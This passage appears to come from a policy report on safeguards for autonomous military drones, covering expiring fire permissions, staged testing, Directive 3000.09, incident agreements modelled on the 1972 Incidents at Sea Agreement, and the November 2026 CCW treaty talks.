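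| Every drone has the same fault | Gradual updates and different software across the fleet | Separate teams can make the same mistake |
| Officers believe a false report | Traceable sources, independent checks and time to decide | Urgent decisions leave no time for them |
| A rival takes an error for an attack | Hotlines, notice of patrols and agreed rules of behaviour | The rival may not believe the explanation |

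### Limits built into the weapon

False satellite signals can defeat a limit on where a drone may attack if the drone relies on satellite positioning alone. A second source that works differently, such as sensors that track the drone's own movement since launch, lets the software detect a disagreement and lock the weapon. But the errors in motion sensors build up over time, so the commander also needs a safety margin. Suppose the authorised zone stretches 10 kilometres from the border and the position error could reach 3 kilometres. The drone should hold its fire in the 3 kilometres nearest the border. The commander would then lose the use of 30% of the zone, including the part where foreign warships are most likely to appear.

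A recall order may not reach every drone, so headquarters can instead give each drone permission to fire for ten minutes at a time and renew it by radio. If the renewals stop, the drone locks its weapon and flies home. In the earlier example of 100 drones with swapped maps, ten missed the recall order and kept firing, which brought the total to 330 wrong attacks. With ten-minute permissions, those ten could make at most one more attack each after headquarters stopped renewing, for a total of at most 310. The other 300 attacks would still happen, because headquarters would keep renewing permission until it noticed the fault.

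Expiring permission also helps to end a war. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall autonomous weapons that have lost contact, so fighting could continue against their wishes. The paper compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

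But an enemy with a jammer could disarm the whole fleet, which gives armed forces a reason to want more autonomy. Some weapons already use a compromise that resists jamming without leaving the whole choice of target to software. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a target after losing the radio link, but only if an operator had already selected it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths if they lost the signal.

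Such a drone still can't attack a warship that appears after the link is lost, whereas Russia's V2U reportedly can. This is a serious disadvantage in war but matters little on a quiet border, where a jammed drone that goes home leaves the water unwatched for a few hours and harms no one. A navy could therefore use strict settings in peacetime and looser ones in war. However, it would probably make the switch during a crisis, when a mistaken attack would do the most harm. Players in RAND's wargame loosened their settings in a crisis to show resolve.

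### Testing in stages and mixing software

Developers can increase a drone's autonomy in steps. It might start in simulations, move to a test range with jamming and decoys, and then fly real patrols unarmed while its software records what it would have attacked. If the software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship at dusk, the error appears in the log without anyone being killed. Armed patrols would come next, first with human approval for attacks and later without it.

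Unarmed patrols also make it more practical to fly enough test missions. In 300 days, a fleet of 100 drones flying once a day could complete the 30,000 missions needed to show that breaches happen less than once in 10,000 missions. But a major software update could require restarting the test. Hegseth's strategy allows 30 days between a new AI model's public release and its deployment. In that time, the same fleet could fly 3,000 missions, enough to support a claim of less than one breach in 1,000. Even the 300-day trial would reveal little about how the drones behave in a crisis if none occurred during it.

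Updating the fleet gradually limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. If ten drones had received the file with the swapped map a week before the other 90, the fleet would have made 30 wrong attacks before headquarters reacted, instead of 300.

A navy can also run different software on different drones. Suppose each version has a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes every drone using it carry out three wrong attacks. A fleet of 100 drones with one version has a 1% chance of 300 wrong attacks. With two versions on 50 drones each, the chance of 150 wrong attacks is about 2%, and the chance of 300 falls to 0.01% if the faults are independent. The average is three wrong attacks a year either way. Mixed software makes incidents smaller but more frequent, which is worthwhile if it would take a large burst of attacks to start a war.

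Separately written programs probably do not fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two drone programs might also share training images, a map supplier or a satellite signal. Using different programs together is still worthwhile, but multiplying their failure rates could underestimate the risk that both fail at once.

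### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 turns some of these precautions into rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, let people end an attack and withstand enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme.

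The directive exempts some supervised defences from that senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden missile attacks. The exemption is understandable because these systems have little time to react, but the Patriot, a weapon of this kind, killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. Nine months after the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had been reviewed or would have to be. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. These reports can expose a bad waiver, but only after it has been granted.

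Officials have acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to an October report by a congressional watchdog described in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those guidelines are separate from the directive, so the finding does not show that anyone has broken the directive's rules.

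The directive may soon change. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that deadline passed in early September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The White House memorandum also calls for a yearly review of the directive. It ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress funds it. The methods and the range could make testing better as well as faster.

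In a letter sent a week after the memorandum, Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He worried about friendly fire and civilian deaths, and about adversaries tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's citizens. Adversaries would have a reason to do this because American forces depend on allies' bases and airspace, and an ally might withdraw permission to use them after such deaths.

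### Safeguards for staff officers

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover stand-alone software that only advises people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should, because software that combines sensor data and picks targets now performs many of the functions that make a weapon autonomous. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven would have to pass the same kind of tests as a drone. Testers would also have to examine the data, because the known error in Minab was an old database entry, and testing the program alone would not have saved the school there.

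In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, including that its systems should be "traceable". Six years later, an analyst could still send out a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship as an ordinary intelligence report. The principle would do more good if it were built into reporting software, which could block any claim without a link to the original document, its date and a note of what AI had contributed. An analyst could get round this by pasting text into a new file. A language model can also cite a genuine document that does not support its claim, so someone still has to open the link and check that it does.

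Independent checks have a different weakness. Commanders rarely know how well their reviewers perform. They could find out by adding known errors to the review queue without telling reviewers, then removing them before anyone acts on the results. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers caught only 12 of 20 planted errors, the commander would have a reason to slow down. The tests would also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

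Militaries have more time to check targets than the pace of modern targeting suggests, at least when they plan an attack in advance. If an independent check of one building took 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. That is little work in a campaign whose start date the attacker chooses. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within those 20 minutes, so a headquarters needs a separate, faster procedure for moving targets. If the two procedures aren't separate, officers will apply the fast one to everything.

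### A declaration without legal force

The best-known international pledge on safeguards for military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, train people to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

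Such promises can still have some effect inside a government. CNAS points out that officials who want more testing can cite a public commitment when colleagues press them to hurry. The commitment helps them less if the state openly acts against it. An American official citing the declaration today would have to explain Hegseth's order to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment".

CNAS raises the question of whether to share good testing methods with rivals. Better tests would make a rival's drones less likely to sink a fishing boat by mistake, but also more effective in battle. A government therefore has to decide whether a rival's reliable weapons are more dangerous to it than unreliable ones. In peacetime, on a border where neither side wants a fight, the unreliable ones are probably more dangerous.

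### An agreement on incidents

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a confidence-building measure for navies that often met at close quarters. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave ships ways to announce their movements, and set up regular talks. CNAS proposes a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous craft. It could include rules of behaviour, notice of deployments in disputed areas, talks between the two militaries and a hotline for incidents in progress.

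The proposed requirement that drones keep their distance from other ships would be much easier to verify than a limit on software, because outsiders can measure that distance by radar but can't inspect a drone's code.

Suppose the two neighbours on the disputed border sign such an agreement. Before each patrol, the drone's owner announces when and where it will fly. The drone must stay at least two kilometres from the other side's vessels, avoid flying straight at them, and broadcast a signal identifying it as uncrewed. If jamming pushes it over the border, the neighbour sees a known patrol drone off its announced course rather than an unexplained attacker. One of the neighbour's officers calls the hotline. If the owner says the drone isn't responding, the agreement could allow the neighbour to shoot it down without either government treating that as an attack.

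The agreement would help less in the case of the misread fishing boat, because the drone might follow every rule until it fired. But the agreement could still require the owner to ground its patrol drones within an hour of the incident, admit observers and share the flight record. A government would find these steps easier to take in a crisis if it had already agreed to them.

Agreed steps also make a refusal stronger evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, the neighbour thought there was a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate, and expected 80% of innocent governments and 20% of guilty ones to ground their fleets and hand over the logs. A refusal should raise its estimate to 63%. If the agreement led 95% of innocent governments to comply and had no effect on guilty ones, a refusal would raise it to 87%. This helps to expose an aggressor, but it endangers an innocent government that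 refuses in order to protect a secret.

Markings could show a neighbour whether a person or software controls a weapon. CNAS suggests paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the missiles are visible, while a light that means "a human must approve each shot" doesn't prove that a human actually must. The categories are also blurry, since a single drone can switch between modes in flight, and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. A neighbour that trusted a marking but misunderstood it could be worse off than one that saw no marking.

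A rule works best if breaking it hurts the side that breaks it. Safe passage for announced and marked drones might meet this test, because a state that hid its drones would risk losing them. CNAS also considers a rule that autonomous craft never fire unless fired on first. If both sides follow it, neither side's drones start a fight. But the rule only works if each drone can correctly detect an attack. In 2003, Patriot batteries detected missiles that did not exist, and a drone with the same problem would fire first because it had wrongly detected an attack.

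Neighbouring states could also keep autonomous craft out of the most dangerous waters. This would help most in disputed areas, but agreement is hardest there because withdrawing patrols can look like giving up a claim.

### Have agreements of this kind worked?

People generally consider the 1972 agreement a success, though nobody can show how many clashes there would have been without it. Other agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued.

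Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in the Himalayas in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths. The restriction on firearms was simple, and each side could see immediately whether the other was complying. A minimum distance for drones is also simple and easy to observe, unlike a promise to test them thoroughly.

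Rules tend to fail when following them puts one side at a military disadvantage. For centuries, European states had rules about how warships could stop and seize merchant ships. In the First World War, a submarine could follow those rules only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Once a war began, states would face similar pressure to drop a rule requiring them to announce drone patrols. An incidents agreement is therefore mainly a way to prevent a war, and neither side should expect it to hold during the fighting.

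In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, wrote in favour of confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. His article is not government policy, but the September 2026 agreement to set up a US–Chinese channel for AI incidents suggests that the idea has gained some official support in China.

### Why is an accident hard to prove?

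If a military drone sinks a fishing boat because its software mistook the boat for a warship, the drone's owner can truthfully say so. But to prove it, the owner would have to show what the camera and radar recorded and why the software classified the boat as a warship. The recordings would reveal how well the sensors work, and the explanation would reveal which features the software looks for, and so how to disguise a warship as a trawler.

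Besides secrecy, tampering is a problem, because the owner holds all the evidence and has had time to change it. Even complete and genuine software would not show whether the sinking was an accident, because a government that wanted to sink the boat could have loaded a faulty target list on purpose.

Cryptography can help reveal later changes to the record. Before each patrol, the owner could give a neutral party separate hashes of the drone's orders and its software. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal what the file contains. After the sinking, the owner could show only the orders, and the neutral party could confirm that they matched their hash. The neighbour would then know that those orders existed before the patrol and forbade attacks on fishing boats, and the software would stay secret. The neighbour still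 would not know whether the drone had carried those orders. Inspectors would need a sealed recorder on board to check that, and few armed forces would want a foreign device inside a weapon.

An incidents agreement will probably work better for weapons that leave their limits than for weapons that misidentify a target, because a border crossing is easier to explain credibly. The neighbour's radar will have tracked the drone's path, and its receivers may have picked up the false satellite signals, so it can check much of the owner's account independently. When a drone misidentifies a target, only the owner can examine the system that made the error.

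### The 2026 treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 the members told a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by consensus, and left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Treaty supporters hoped the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would start negotiations based on that work.

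There were signs of trouble beforehand. In September, American and Russian opposition had already cast doubt on the outcome of the experts' talks, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A Peruvian diplomat then drafted a compromise with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the conference week. Its wording then grew weaker by stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced:

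| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

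The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to the legal news site Jurist. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts' new task is some progress from the 2023 wording, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the United States and Russia can block a binding version in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

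The number of states that support a treaty depends on what they are asked. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against. During the conference, the group counted 98 states that Jurist describes as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. More than 70 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' existing text. *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, joined an Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but Britain did not. Support is broad by every count, but much less common among the states that build the most advanced weapons.

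The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference and largely wants each state to set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Russia argued that those laws already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it insisted that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and decide by consensus. Its chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

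Trump's June memorandum doesn't mention the treaty but may help explain American reluctance. In it, he accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". An official who believes that will expect the United States to obey a treaty while its rivals cheat. This fear has some basis, because a ban on software that chooses targets is very hard to verify. An update can switch the same drone overnight from requiring human approval to working without it.

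Existing law is only a partial safeguard, though some argue it is sufficient. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a government that ordered the sinking of a fishing boat would break them. But they set no general standard for how reliably a drone must recognise a boat or obey a recall order. Most governments at the conference thought these laws were written without automated targeting in mind.

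### Can a treaty prevent malfunctions?

A treaty about how states intend to use their weapons might not address malfunctions, which nobody intends. Even if both neighbours promised never to attack civilians with autonomous weapons, the drone would still sink the fishing boat, without the drone's owner meaning to break the promise.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A ban on targeting people would not clearly cover a patrol drone that hunts warships, even though ships have crews. A ban on uncontrollable systems would address malfunctions directly, but states would have to agree on how much control is adequate, and governments are likely to say that their own drones meet the standard.

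The CCW already contains a more precise model. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Both the United States and Russia accepted the protocol. These limits apply after the user has lost control of the weapon, whatever the user intended.

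A similar rule for drones might require that no more than one in 1,000 could still fire an hour after its permission expired. Engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it, and they could run many on a bench without a target. A rival could not verify the result from outside, but it would have less reason to suspect cheating, because a navy gains little from drones it cannot switch off. The rule would not protect a boat if a drone misidentified it while still permitted to fire.

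Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that object, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A drone treaty without them would not legally bind the forces most likely to meet in a crisis, although it might make some weapons harder to sell or to defend publicly. An incidents agreement needs far fewer signatures; the 1972 agreement, for example, was between just two countries, which were nuclear rivals.
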